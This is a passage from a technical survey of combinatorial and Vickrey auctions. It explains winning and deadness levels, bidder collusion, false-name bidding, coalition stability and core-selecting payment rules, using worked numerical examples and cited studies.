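Researchers had studied this kind of feedback long before video advertising, mostly for auctions in which bidders can keep adding bids. Adomavicius and Gupta (2005), in *Toward Comprehensive Real-Time Bidder Support in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, introduced two prices for each package. A bid above the *winning level* would win immediately if no other bid changed. A bid at or below the *deadness level* cannot win, whatever bids arrive later.

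Suppose an auction for two items, P and Q, has received bids of 2 for P, 4 for Q and 8 for both, so the bid of 8 is winning. A new bid for Q would need to exceed 6 to win together with the bid for P, so the winning level for Q is 6. The deadness level is 4, because the seller would never accept less for Q than the 4 already offered. A bid of 5 would lose for now but could still win if someone later bid more for P.

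The winning level is the current bid plus its Vickrey raise. The bidder who offered 4 for Q has a Vickrey raise of 8 − 6 = 2, so its winning level is 6. The deadness level has no counterpart among the limits on discounts and raises, because it relies on earlier bids staying in force. If bidders could withdraw or lower their bids, a dead bid might be able to win again.

*Effect of Information Feedback on Bidder Behavior in Continuous Combinatorial Auctions* (Adomavicius, Curley and colleagues, 2012) tested whether these levels help real people. Groups of three students bid for six plots of land around a lake, and neighbouring plots were worth more together. In one version, each student had a favourite plot and valued the others less the farther they were from it. In the other, the values were random. All the students could see every bid. Some could also see which bids were currently winning,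 and some of those could also look up the winning and deadness levels of any package.

The final allocations achieved these average shares of the highest possible value:

| Information | Favourite plots | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 86.23% | 78.78% |
| All bids and current winners | 90.64% | 86.74% |
| All bids, current winners and both levels | 93.48% | 89.39% |

Showing the current winners improved the results, though in the version with favourite plots the improvement was significant only at the 10% level. Adding the two levels raised the averages again, but the increase was not statistically significant. With only 13 to 15 auctions for each figure, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

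The effect on individual bids was much clearer. When students could see the levels, about 6% of their bids were already dead when placed. Without the levels, the share was roughly 30% when students had favourite plots and 40% when values were random. Winning bids were also closer to the minimum needed, at about $10 above it with the levels and about $25 above it when students could see only the bids and the current winners.

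*Ascending Combinatorial Auctions with Allocation Constraints* (Petrakis, Ziegler and Bichler, 2013) studies auctions that use winning or deadness levels as asking prices. With deadness levels, the auction finds the best allocation if each bidder always bids on the package that would be most profitable at the current prices. If bidder submodularity also holds, meaning that a bidder adds less value to a larger group, no bidder can gain by departing from this strategy while the others follow it. Submodularity fails in the running example, so bidders 2 and 3 may still hold back, each hoping the other will raise its bid.

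An ordinary winning level is the bid a loser needs in order to win if nobody else raises theirs. The coalitional winning levels of Bichler and colleagues are the bids needed if a whole losing group raises its bids together. In one of their examples, the winning bids are 22 for the package AB and 8 for C, a total of 30. Two losers bid 20 for the package AC and 7 for B, which is 3 short. Their ordinary winning levels are 23 and 10, so each would have to add the full 3, but at their coalitional levels of 21.50 and 8.50 each adds 1.50.

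In laboratory experiments, auctions that used coalitional levels as asking prices produced significantly better allocations than earlier ascending designs, and in fewer rounds. The benefits were weaker and less consistent in the Leuven experiments, where students received group information only as advice.

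## When do losing bidders profit by raising their bids together in a Vickrey auction?

Losing bidders can profit by raising their bids together when each one's higher bid lowers the price another pays. Suppose bidder 1 values a pair of items at 10, and bidders 2 and 3 value one item each at 2. If all three bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 4, the sum of the other two bids. If bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10 instead, the bids match those in the running example, so they win and each pays nothing.

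| | Honest bids | Bidders 2 and 3 bid 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the allocation | 10 | 4 |
| Bidder 1's profit | 6 | 0 |
| Profit of bidders 2 and 3 together | 0 | 4 |
| Seller's revenue | 4 | 0 |

Bidder 2's price is V(N∖2) minus bidder 3's bid, b₃. Without bidder 2, the seller could get 10 from bidder 1, so the price is 10 − b₃, or zero if b₃ is more than 10. Each dollar that bidder 3 adds, up to a bid of 10, therefore saves bidder 2 a dollar, and vice versa.

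Bidders 2 and 3 win the pair from bidder 1 once their raises total more than 6, but they can still lose money. If they bid 5.01 each, for example, each pays 4.99 for an item worth 2. With equal bids, each must bid more than 8 to profit, a raise of more than 6. With bids of 10 and 7, the coalition gains 1 in total, but the bidder who bid 10 pays 3 and loses 1, so it would need compensation from its partner.

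At honest bids, the coalition's joint marginal contribution is V(N) − V(N∖{2,3}) = 10 − 10 = 0, yet it earns 4. The Vickrey rule allows this because, after the raises, it credits each winner separately with the whole 10 that the two appear to add together. Under pay-as-bid, they would have to pay at least 10 for items worth 4 to them. (A later section covers other payment rules that remove the profit.)

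### Each bidder depends on its partner

Bidder 2's own raise does nothing for bidder 2 if bidder 3 has already bid 10. An honest bid of 2 would also win, since 2 + 10 is more than 10, and the price would still be zero. Bidder 2's profit depends on both bids as follows:

| | Bidder 3 bids 2 | Bidder 3 bids 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 bids 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 bids 10 | −6 | 2 |

Bidding 10 is never better for bidder 2 than bidding honestly, and it is much worse if bidder 3 backs out. Neither bidder gains or loses anything by breaking the agreement.

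The colluders also need to know something about their rivals' bids. If bidder 1 turns out to bid 15, bids of 10 still win, but each colluder pays 5 and loses 3. They can avoid this by bidding 1,000 each, because bidder 1 can then raise their prices only by bidding more than 1,000. But no bid, however high, protects them from an unexpected rival for a single item. If a fourth bidder offers 9 for one item, each colluder pays 9 and loses 7.

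### When colluders can win everything for free

*Revenue failures and collusion in combinatorial auctions and exchanges with VCG payments* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) studies how much damage colluders can do when the other bids are fixed. *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) gives a fuller account. They cover four settings: auctions with free disposal, procurement with free disposal, auctions or procurement without it, and exchanges, where participants can both buy and sell.

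In an ordinary auction with free disposal, the worst outcome for the seller is that the colluders win every item and pay nothing. They can do this if and only if they can divide the items so that every package an outsider bids on contains items from at least two colluders' shares.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one colluder's share contains a whole package for which an outsider bid 3. If that colluder left, the seller could sell the package to the outsider without taking anything from anyone else, so the colluder must pay at least 3.

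The condition is sufficient because each colluder can bid a huge amount for its own share. If one colluder then leaves, the others still win their shares, which together include at least one item from every package the outsiders want. No outsider can win, so the departure doesn't help anyone, and the colluder's price is zero.

In the example above, bidder 1 wants only the pair, so bidders 2 and 3 can take one item each. Suppose instead that there are three items, A, B and C, and outsiders bid on AB and BC. Two colluders can still win everything for free if one takes B and the other takes A and C. If an outsider also bids on AC, they no longer can, because one of them must hold two items and some outsider wants those two. Three colluders could still do it by taking one item each.

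Colluders can profit even when they pay for their items. If bidder 1 also offers 1 for a single item, bidders 2 and 3 each pay 1 and still gain 1.

This problem is much worse with several items than with one. In a Vickrey auction for a single item, colluders can never pay less than the highest outside bid. With two items, suppose two outsiders each bid N for the pair. The seller would receive N if nobody else took part, but if two more bidders each offer N + 1 for a different item, the revenue falls to zero.

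Conitzer shows that a first-price auction would raise much more revenue if these four bids were the bidders' true values and everyone knew them. For N of at least 9, expected revenue in any equilibrium is at least N/8. If it were lower, revenue would be below N/4 more than half the time, so any of these bidders could bid N/4 for the pair and win at least half the time, earning at least 3N/8 on average. But of the two pair bidders and either single-item bidder, at most one can win what it wants. At least one of these three therefore wins at most a third of the time and earns at most (N + 1)/3 on average. This is less than 3N/8, so that bidder would do better by bidding N/4 for the pair, which contradicts equilibrium.

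Conitzer also proves that colluders who can win everything for free can do so in a self-enforcing way, so that no colluder can gain by changing only its own bid. If a colluder has bid enough for its items, a partner who tried to take them as well would pay more than they are worth to it. However, as the table above shows, this doesn't give a colluder a positive reason to keep its promise.

Finding a suitable division is, like winner determination, computationally hard (NP-complete), even with two colluders. Conitzer points out that colluders may therefore fail to find a profitable plan, but the seller may also be unable to check that none exists. This difficulty is weak protection when the stakes are high, because colluders may be willing to spend a lot of computing time on a large auction. Many auctions, including the one with bidders 1, 2 and 3, can also be solved by inspection.

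### Procurement, compulsory sales and exchanges

In procurement, the buyer chooses the cheapest set of offers, and a Vickrey payment is a supplier's offer plus the amount by which its participation lowers the total cost. Losers who want to win together therefore lower their offers. Suppose a buyer needs two parts, one supplier offers both for 10, and two others can make one part each at a cost of 8. If those two offer their true costs, they lose. If both offer zero, each wins and receives 10, because the buyer would have to pay the first supplier 10 if either one were absent. Each gains 2, and the buyer pays 20.

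In Conitzer's general version, the buyer needs m items, two suppliers offer all of them for N, and m others offer one item each for zero. The buyer then pays mN instead of N. If these offers were the suppliers' true costs and everyone knew them, the buyer would pay at most N under first-price rules in any equilibrium where suppliers don't randomise their offers. If they do randomise, the expected payment can be arbitrarily high.

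More generally, let N be the lowest cost of buying everything from outsiders. No colluder can receive more than N. All of the colluders can receive N each if and only if there is a separate set of items for each of them that outsiders can't supply for less than N. In the example with two parts, each part is such a set, because the only outside offer covers both parts and costs 10.

Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam (2016), in *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions*, study a buyer who needs a route through a network. Colluders can increase their profits and can sometimes extract any amount the buyer is willing to offer. Computing a coalition's possible gain is NP-complete in general, though fast methods exist for some special cases.

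Without free disposal, the seller may have to pay the winners. Suppose the seller must allocate both items, and no bidder will accept an item it didn't ask for. Bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair, and bidders 2 and 3 each bid 1,010 for a different item. If bidder 2 leaves, nobody will take its item on its own, so the seller has to give both items to bidder 1. Bidder 2's Vickrey payment is therefore 10 − 1,010 = −1,000. Bidder 3's payment is the same, and higher bids would earn them both more.

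Losing bidders can profit by raising their bids together whenever they can divide the items so that outside bids can't exactly fill any one colluder's share. The seller must also be able to allocate every item if any one colluder leaves, or that colluder's price is undefined. If outside bids could exactly fill a colluder's share, the seller would accept them when that colluder was absent, so the colluder's price couldn't be negative. Checking even one proposed division is hard in general because it requires solving the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete.

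As with the video break in an earlier section, the price is negative only because the seller removes bidder 2 from the auction instead of ignoring its bids.

In an exchange, two colluders may not need an outside rival to profit. Suppose Fay owns a stamp, Gus owns a coin, and each claims that swapping them is worth 1,000. Gus gets a stated value of 1,000 if Fay takes part and 0 if she doesn't, since there is no swap without her. Fay's Vickrey payment is therefore 0 − 1,000 = −1,000, so the exchange owes her 1,000, and it owes Gus the same. They can claim any amount, as long as nobody else can take either side of the swap.

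### One bidder with several names

A single bidder can act as a coalition of losers by bidding under several names, without having to find a partner, trust one or share the profit. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 are the same company, which values each item at 2 and both at 4. Under one name, it can't profit by misstating its values, because the Vickrey rule is strategy-proof. If it registers twice and bids 10 for one item under each name, it wins both for free and gains 4.

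Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that extra identities are easy to create online, where an email address may be enough. They call an auction false-name-proof if no bidder can ever do better than by bidding its true values under one name. In their example, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and both at 14, while a rival offers 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder would win both items and pay 12. If it used two names that bid 7 for one item each, each name would pay 5, for a total of 10. If each name bid 12 instead, the bidder would pay nothing.

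No other payment rule can fully solve this problem if the auction must always choose the most valuable allocation. The proof by Yokoo and colleagues, with numbers chosen to match the running example, starts by assuming that some auction is false-name-proof and always chooses the most valuable allocation. Suppose a rival offers 10 for the pair.

First, suppose two separate bidders value one item each at 8. They should win. Either would still win if its value were only just above 2, and a winner can't be made to pay more than its value. A winner's payment also can't depend on its bid as long as it wins the same item, so each pays at most 2.

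Now suppose one bidder values each item at 8 and the pair at 16. It could pose as the two bidders above and pay at most 4, so the auction must charge it no more than 4 when it bids under its own name.

Finally, suppose the bidder values each item at 4 and both at 8. It should lose to the rival's 10. But if it claims to value them at 8 each, it wins both for at most 4 and gains at least 4. The auction therefore isn't strategy-proof even when everyone has only one name, which contradicts the assumption.

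### How many names to use

Sher (2008), in *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism*, asks how a bidder, Ann, who knows her rivals' bids can win a given package most cheaply by bidding under extra names, called shills. Sher shows that Ann's names should never compete with each other, so she divides the package among them. If she wants every item and bids high enough under each name, she pays for each name's share what the rivals would bid for that share alone.

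With two items, the best number of names depends on how the rival values them:

| Rival's bid for one item | Rival's bid for both | Ann's cost with one name | Ann's cost with two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The second row is Sher's example. Ann values each item at 1.50 and both at 3, so she loses if she bids honestly against a rival who offers 4 for both. If she instead bids 3.50 for each item under a different name, she wins both for 2 and gains 1.

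If the items are complements for the rivals, Ann should use a separate name for each item she wants. If they are substitutes, extra names don't help and may raise her payment. Sher notes that merging is the opposite of using shills, so the last row also describes two colluders who would save 4 by bidding as one company. In the first row, merging would cost them 10 more.

When rivals see some items as complements and others as substitutes, a bidder may pay least by using several names but fewer than one per item. Suppose one rival offers 6 for either A or B but doesn't want both, and another offers 8 for B and C together. If Ann wins all three items under one name, she pays 14, because without her the first rival would get A for 6 and the second would get B and C for 8. If she uses a separate name for each item, she pays 6 for A, 6 for B and nothing for C, for a total of 12. The cheapest plan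 is to use one name for A and B and another for C, for a total of 6.

Choosing the best division among names is as hard as finding the winners of a combinatorial auction. Sher also proves that when bidders can use shills, no bidding strategy is best against every set of rival bids. Shilling sometimes earns Ann more than bidding honestly under one name, but unlike honest bidding, it can lose money if she has misjudged her rivals.

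### When losers can't profit

Losing bidders cannot profit by raising their bids together if bidder submodularity holds, meaning that a bidder adds no more value to a larger group than to a smaller one. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (Karaca, 2020) gives a short proof for procurement, and the same steps work for an ordinary auction.

Let i be a member of a losing coalition, and let R be the set of bidders outside the coalition. The others in the coalition submit their new bids, and the seller chooses allocation x. Write V′ for the highest total when i bids honestly and its partners submit their new bids. Then i's profit satisfies

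v_i(x) + Σ b_j(x) − V′(N∖i), summing over the bidders j other than i,

≤ V′(N) − V′(N∖i)

≤ V′(R ∪ i) − V′(R)

= 0.

The first inequality holds because V′(N) is the best total among all the allocations the seller could choose, and x is one of them. The same argument makes the Vickrey rule strategy-proof, and it needs no special condition.

The second inequality needs bidder submodularity, which implies that i adds at least as much to the outsiders alone as to the larger group of everyone else. The final expression is zero because the whole coalition loses when everyone bids honestly, so the outsiders already reach the highest total without i.

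In the central example, bidder 2's profit is 2, and the first inequality holds because V′(N) − V′(N∖2) = 12 − 10 = 2. The second fails because bidder 2 adds 10 − 10 = 0 when only bidder 1 is present. Bidder 2 adds value only because bidder 3 bids 10.

This proof requires submodularity to hold for the submitted bids, including the partners' false ones, not just for the true values. Similarly, Yokoo and colleagues prove that the Vickrey auction is false-name-proof if bidder submodularity holds for every set of values that bidders could have and nobody may report other values. If another bidder could submit a report that broke the condition, using false names might become profitable.

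Ausubel and Milgrom avoid this difficulty by putting the condition on the outsiders' values for goods. If the goods are substitutes for every outsider, losers can't profit, whatever they bid. Each colluder pays at least what its items would add to the outsiders' total value if the outsiders got them back. The outsiders have also lost the other colluders' items, and with substitutes that makes each remaining item worth at least as much to them as before. The colluder therefore pays at least the price it would have faced alone. That price is at least its value for the items, because otherwise it wouldn't have been a loser.

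For instance, suppose bidder 1 offers 5 for one item and 10 for two. If bidders 2 and 3 bid 10 each, they still win, but each pays 5 for an item worth 2 to them. Bidder 2 pays 5 because, without it, bidder 1's offer of 5 would win that item, however much bidder 3 had bid.

The argument is simpler when the items are identical and no bidder wants more than one. All the winners pay the highest rejected bid. If some losers overbid and win, they displace winners who valued the items at least as much, and the price is at least what the displaced winners bid, so the overbidders cannot profit. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* extends this result to colluders who would have won by bidding honestly, and attributes it to the absence of complementarities.

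Ausubel and Milgrom also prove a converse, under the same assumptions as their earlier result about the core. If even one bidder may have values for which the goods aren't substitutes, the others may have values that make it profitable for losing bidders to raise their bids together. The same condition determines whether shills can profit and whether the seller's revenue can fall when another bidder joins.

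In their construction, only one bidder has to lie. Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for A and B together and nothing for either alone. Hana values A and B at 5 each, and Ivo values only A, at 5. If everyone bids honestly, Hana and Ivo gain nothing. If Ivo instead bids 10 for A, he wins it and pays 5, which is what it is worth to him. Hana then wins B for nothing and gains 5. Ivo could do this as a favour, or Hana could enter the extra bid herself under Ivo's name.

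Ausubel and Milgrom stress that sellers expect the most benefit from package bidding when goods are complements, which is also when this kind of collusion can't be ruled out.

### The same condition in procurement

For procurement, let J(S) be the lowest cost at which the buyer can get what it needs from the suppliers in S. The matching condition is that J is supermodular, meaning that adding a supplier to a larger group saves no more than adding it to a smaller one. With J′ defined like V′ above, the proof becomes

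profit of i ≤ J′(N∖i) − J′(N) ≤ J′(R) − J′(R ∪ i) = 0,

and again only the second inequality needs the condition.

*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) looks for rules in electricity markets that prevent coalitions from profiting this way. If the buyer needs a fixed amount of one kind of power, it is enough that each supplier's cost per extra unit rises with the amount it supplies. A supplier that offers 800 megawatts for $600, but won't sell half of that separately, violates the rule. A competitor with a cost of $700 for the same 800 megawatts would lose if it bid honestly. But it could enter under two names, offer 400 megawatts for nothing under each, and be paid $600 for each offer.

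With several kinds of power, rising costs aren't enough, because the buyer's own requirements can create complements. In another example, a buyer needs 100 megawatts each of types B and C, but 100 megawatts of type A can replace both. The offers, each for 100 megawatts, are:

| Supplier | Type | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $500 |
| 2 | B | $350 |
| 3 | B | $400 |
| 4 | C | $250 |
| 5 | C | $400 |

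Supplier 1 wins with honest offers and receives $600, the cost of the next best choice. If suppliers 2 and 4 both offer their power for nothing, they win and receive $400 each. Their costs add up to $600, so together they gain $200, and the buyer pays $800 instead of $600.

Karaca and colleagues then change the buyer's requirement to 200 megawatts in total. Type A can now replace B or C, but 100 megawatts of it can no longer replace both. This makes J supermodular. Suppliers 2 and 4 win when everyone bids truthfully, and they receive $400 each. They would receive the same amount if both offered their power for nothing.

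## When do bidders for identical items profit by lowering their bids together?

In a Vickrey auction of identical items, winners can profit by withdrawing bids that would have lost anyway, because one winner's losing bids can set another winner's price. Suppose two units are on sale, and no bidder values a second unit more than its first:

| Bidder | Value of first unit | Value of second unit |
|---|---|---|
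| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

If everyone bids honestly, A and B win one unit each. A bidder who wins k units pays the k highest losing bids of the others, so A pays B's second-unit bid of 7, and B pays A's second-unit bid of 8. If A and B both withdraw their second bids, they still win one unit each, but each pays only 1, C's bid, which is now the highest losing bid. A's profit rises from 3 to 9 and B's from 1 to 8, while the seller's revenue falls from 15 to 2.

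A's second bid affects the price B pays but not the price A pays. A therefore loses nothing by withdrawing that bid and would gain nothing by secretly leaving it in.

A constant discount would not have this effect. If A takes 3 off each of its bids, it offers 7 for one unit and 15 for two, so a second unit still adds 8 to its bid and B still pays 8.

### When withdrawing losing bids is not enough

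Now suppose A values a first unit at 9, B values a first unit at 8, and each values a second unit at 1. C bids 3 for its first unit and 2 for its second. If A and B bid honestly, they again win one unit each and pay 3 each. Withdrawing their second bids would not lower these prices, because C's bid of 3 sets both.

A and B can still save money. Each pays 3 because C would take that bidder's unit for 3 if only that bidder left. If both left, C would bid only 3 + 2 = 5 for the two units, so a single bidder who won both would pay 5 instead of 6. A can therefore bid 9 and 8 while B bids nothing, and then pass one unit to B.

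Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, describe the general scheme, building on a 2010 paper by Bachrach:

1. The colluders work out how many units, q, they would win in total with honest bids.
2. They pool their values for individual units and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. One member, the proxy, bids the q highest values on the list and zero for any further units.
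4. The other members bid zero.

The bidders then have to trade units for money among themselves. In the example, A ends the auction owing 5 and holding a second unit that is worth only 1 to it, while B has nothing. Honest bids would have earned A 6 and B 5, so both are at least as well off as under honest bidding if B pays A between 2 and 3 for the second unit.

B can't gain by breaking the agreement during the auction, because A's second bid is 8 and B would have to pay 8 for a unit it values at 8. But after the auction, B depends on A to hand over the unit, so a seller who can prevent resale can stop this scheme. Preventing resale doesn't stop the simpler scheme in which each winner withdraws its losing bids.

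The colluders don't need to know the outsiders' values, although Bachrach and colleagues assume that they know these as well as each other's. The proxy is a single bidder and the Vickrey rule is strategy-proof, so the proxy can't do better than to bid what each number of units is truly worth to the whole coalition. Sher proves that when the goods are substitutes for the outsiders, bidding this way is best for the coalition whatever the outsiders bid. The scheme is therefore much safer than joint overbidding by losing bidders.

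Sher splits the coalition's saving into two parts. The *competition effect* is the change in the coalition's total payment when members withdraw their losing bids. The *integration effect* is the further change when they merge into one bidder. The table shows both effects for the two auctions above and for bidders 2 and 3 in the running example.

| Outside bids | Payment with honest bids | Losing bids withdrawn | One bidder for the coalition |
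|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 for the pair only | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The competition effect never raises the payment. Merging is the reverse of bidding under false names, so the integration effect never raises the payment if the goods are substitutes for the outsiders, and never lowers it if they are complements. In Ausubel and Milgrom's version of the last row, two small bidders who would win their spectrum licences for nothing by bidding separately would have to pay $2 billion if they merged. They would merge only if merging made the licences worth at least $2 billion more to them.

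Sher also shows that a seller can rarely avoid both kinds of manipulation. Unless the outsiders' combined bid for a package always equals the sum of their bids for its items, either some bidder could gain by bidding under several false names, or some coalition could gain by merging, even after its members have removed all competition among themselves.

### The most a coalition can gain

In the first two auctions, the coalition's profit equals its joint marginal contribution, the value that would be lost if A and B both left. In the first, the winning allocation is worth 19 and C alone would get 2 from the two units, so the contribution is 17. Together, A and B also earn 17, because their units are worth 19 to them and they pay 2. In the second, the contribution and the profit are both 17 − 5 = 12.

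A coalition can't do better than this, by raising or lowering its bids, if the outsiders bid honestly and value each further unit no more than the one before. To see why, let W(k) be the highest total that the outsiders would bid for k units. Suppose that t units are on sale and the colluders win m of them, with q_i going to member i. If i left, the seller could sell its units to the outsiders, so i pays at least

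W(t − m + q_i) − W(t − m).

This values each member's units as if they were the first extra units the outsiders received. If the outsiders received all m units, they would bid less, or at most the same, for the later ones. The members' payments therefore add up to at least W(t) − W(t − m), and the coalition's profit is at most

[members' value for their m units + W(t − m)] − W(t).

The bracketed term is the true value of one feasible allocation, so it can't exceed V(N). W(t) is the most the outsiders could get from all the units, which is V(N∖S). The coalition S therefore earns at most V(N) − V(N∖S), where V is calculated from true values.

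With complements, the separate payments can add up to less than W(t) − W(t − m), so this limit may not hold. In the running example, bidders 2 and 3 earn 20 without colluding, which is more than their joint marginal contribution of 10.

How much does collusion add to what the members would have earned anyway? An honest bidder's Vickrey profit is its own marginal contribution, so the most that a coalition S can gain by colluding is

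[V(N) − V(N∖S)] − Σ [V(N) − V(N∖i)], summing over the members i of S.

This difference is 17 − (3 + 1) = 13 in the first auction and 12 − (6 + 5) = 1 in the second. An earlier section used it to test whether winners could all take their largest individual discounts at once. If the difference is positive, they can, but they also have a reason to collude. Collusion gains them nothing if the difference is zero, as it would be in the second auction if C bid 3 for each unit instead of 3 and 2.

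Sher proves that when the goods are substitutes for the outsiders, every coalition has a best strategy that keeps the allocation efficient and leaves no outsider worse off than if the coalition had bid honestly. Any gain to the coalition from this strategy therefore comes from the seller's revenue.

### Why colluders can agree on how to share the gain

Colluders can always share their profit so that no smaller group has a reason to leave, if no bidder values an additional unit more than the one before. Bachrach and colleagues prove this by treating the agreement as a cooperative game in which each coalition's value is the most it could earn by colluding while everyone else bids honestly. They show that this game is convex, meaning that a bidder adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

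Bidder submodularity gives a short explanation. When bidder i joins coalition S, the coalition's profit rises from V(N) − V(N∖S) to V(N) − V(N∖(S ∪ i)). The increase is

V(N∖S) − V(N∖(S ∪ i)),

which is what i had been adding to the group outside the coalition. As the coalition grows, the outside group shrinks, so this increase never gets smaller.

In the first auction, the possible coalitions earn:

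| Coalition | Profit |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 17 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 19 |

If all three collude, they get both units for nothing and have 19 to share. A division of the 19 is in the core of this game if every smaller group receives at least what it could earn by colluding on its own. The seller is not a player here, unlike in the core used to limit discounts. Every convex game has a non-empty core that contains the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

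A adds 3 if it joins first or when only C has joined, 16 if only B has joined, and 18 if it joins last. The average over the six possible joining orders gives A about 10.17, B about 8.17 and C about 0.67. C would never have won a unit, but its absence saves A and B a total of 2, so they are willing to pay it to stay away. If C's payment were above 2, A and B would do better to collude without it.

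Averaging over every order quickly becomes impractical, since ten colluders could join in more than 3.6 million orders. Bachrach and colleagues note that a fast method exists if all but a fixed number of bidders have the same values for each unit.

This kind of stability assumes that when some members leave, the rest return to honest bidding. If A left but B and C still held back their losing bids, A would win its unit at a price of zero and have no reason to share the saving. A bidder may therefore prefer to stay out of the coalition while the others collude.

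When bidders complement each other, there may be no stable way to share the gain. Bachrach and colleagues, in their work on buying routes through a network, give an example with three routes. One pair of suppliers owns the two links of the cheapest route, which cost 4 each. A single supplier offers a direct link for 10. Another pair owns the two links of the third route, which cost 12 in total.

With honest offers, the first pair wins and receives 6 per link, for a joint profit of 4. If both of its members offer their links for nothing, each receives 10 and their joint profit is 12. The second pair can also profit by offering its links for nothing while everyone else is honest. Its members then win and receive 8 each, for a joint profit of 4.

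If the two pairs collude, they still can't earn more than 12 in total, because the buyer needs only one route and won't pay more than 10 for either of its links. But the first pair could earn 12 on its own and the second could earn 4, which adds up to 16, so however they split the 12, at least one pair would do better by leaving. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that such disagreements can be a barrier to collusion. The barrier disappears in some simpler cases where all the colluders own links on the same route, because the game is then convex again.

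### When each bidder wants only one unit

*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* studies Vickrey auctions in which each bidder wants one unit and submits one bid, so all the winners pay the highest losing bid. The colluders can pay each other, but none of them can bid for several units on the others' behalf, so they may be able to lower the price only by giving up units.

In one example, five bidders value a unit at 1, 70, 101, 102 and 103, and three units are on sale. With honest bids, the top three win and pay 70 each. If the bidders with values of 101 and 103 collude but both keep their units, the price stays at 70 and they earn 31 + 33 = 64 together. If the bidder with a value of 101 bids zero instead, the bidder with a value of 70 wins a unit in its place and the price falls to 1. The other colluder then earns 102, but must pay its partner at least 31 for giving up a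 unit.

As with overbidding by losers, colluders can't gain by winning more units than they would have won by bidding honestly, because the price would be at least the bid of an outsider they displaced. Each colluder therefore bids its true value if it is meant to win and zero otherwise.

No outsider loses from this collusion, since the price can't rise and outsiders win at least as many units as before. In the example, profit rises from 32 to 101 for the outsider with a value of 102, and from 0 to 69 for the one with a value of 70. The seller's revenue falls from 210 to 3, and the total value of the allocation falls from 306 to 275.

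Total value falls here because neither colluder can bid for two units. If they merged into one bidder, they would bid 103 and 101, win both units and pay 70 + 1 = 71. Their profit would be 133, which is their full joint marginal contribution, and the units would still go to the bidders who value them most. The third winner would pay 70, so the seller would collect 141 instead of 3. In this case, a limit of one unit per bidder makes collusion far more costly to the seller, even though it may look like a safeguard.

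The paper also proves that the total value and the revenue are at least as high with the colluders as they would be with only the outsiders. In the example, without the colluders, the three outsiders would each have taken one unit for free, for a total value of 173.

The seller can also make up for collusion by attracting more honest bidders. Suppose it adds as many bidders as there are colluders, the newcomers stay honest, and all the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. Then the expected total value is at least as high as in the original auction with everyone honest. At worst, every colluder bids zero, which still leaves as many honest bidders as there were bidders in the original auction. The same reasoning applies to expected revenue.

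In simulations with 110 bidders and 10 units, collusion by 90% of the bidders cut revenue to 49% of its level under honest bidding when values came from a uniform distribution, and to 39% when they came from an exponential one. The seller still collected that much partly because about 11 honest bidders remained, roughly one more than the number of units.

### How many coalitions could gain?

*Stability Scores* (Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2018) compares auctions by counting the coalitions that could profit. An auction's stability score lists, for each coalition size, how many coalitions could change their bids together so that at least one member is better off and none is worse off, without side payments. Lower counts mean a more stable outcome.

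The paper applies this measure to search advertising, where each advertiser can win one slot on a page and higher slots get more clicks. The clicks are like identical units sold in bundles of different sizes. It compares the Vickrey rule with the generalized second-price (GSP) auction, in which each winner pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it.

Suppose two slots get 200 and 100 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 6 and 2. Under the Vickrey rule with honest bids, the first advertiser wins the top slot at 4 per click and the second wins the other slot at 2 per click. In a GSP auction, advertisers have a reason to bid below their values. In one equilibrium, the second advertiser bids 4 and the third bids 2, which gives the same slots and prices as the Vickrey rule.

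The outcomes are identical, but all three pairs can profit under the Vickrey rule, while only the two pairs of neighbours can under GSP. Under the Vickrey rule, if the third advertiser lowers its bid to zero, the first saves 200, because the third's bid is part of what the first pays. Under GSP, the third's bid affects only the price of the second slot, so the first advertiser would have to move down to that slot to benefit. It would then get 100 free clicks worth 1,000 to it, which is less than the 1,200 it already earns in the top slot.

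With s slots, any two winners can gain under the Vickrey rule, and so can any winner together with the highest-ranked loser. That makes s(s + 1)/2 pairs, or 55 with ten slots. In the GSP equilibrium, the number depends on how quickly values and clicks fall down the ranking:

| Gaps between successive values | Gaps between successive click counts | Pairs that can gain with ten slots |
|---|---|---|
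| At least halve at each step down | Shrink or stay equal | 10 |
| At least double at each step down | Grow or stay equal | 55 |

In the first case, the top advertisers would lose too much by moving down, so only neighbours can help each other. When all the gaps are equal, the number of pairs that can gain grows roughly in proportion to s√s, more slowly than under the Vickrey rule. A larger coalition can gain in the GSP equilibrium only if it contains a pair that can gain alone.

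These counts don't measure how much a coalition gains or how easily it could form. In both ad auctions, at least one member of every coalition gains nothing, so that member has no reason to take part without side payments. A and B, by contrast, both profited without paying each other, because each had a losing bid that set the other's price.

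## How do core-selecting payment rules limit what a coalition can gain?

In a core-selecting auction, a coalition cannot earn more than its joint marginal contribution, whatever its members bid. Such an auction picks the allocation with the highest total bid, then sets payments that put the outcome in the core when the bids are treated as true values. Pay-as-bid is one core-selecting rule, and others charge the winners less.

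To state the limit exactly, let S be the coalition and hold the outsiders' bids fixed. Write V*(N) for the highest total the seller could reach if the members of S bid their true values. Then, for any bids the members actually submit,

joint profit of S ≤ V*(N) − V(N∖S).

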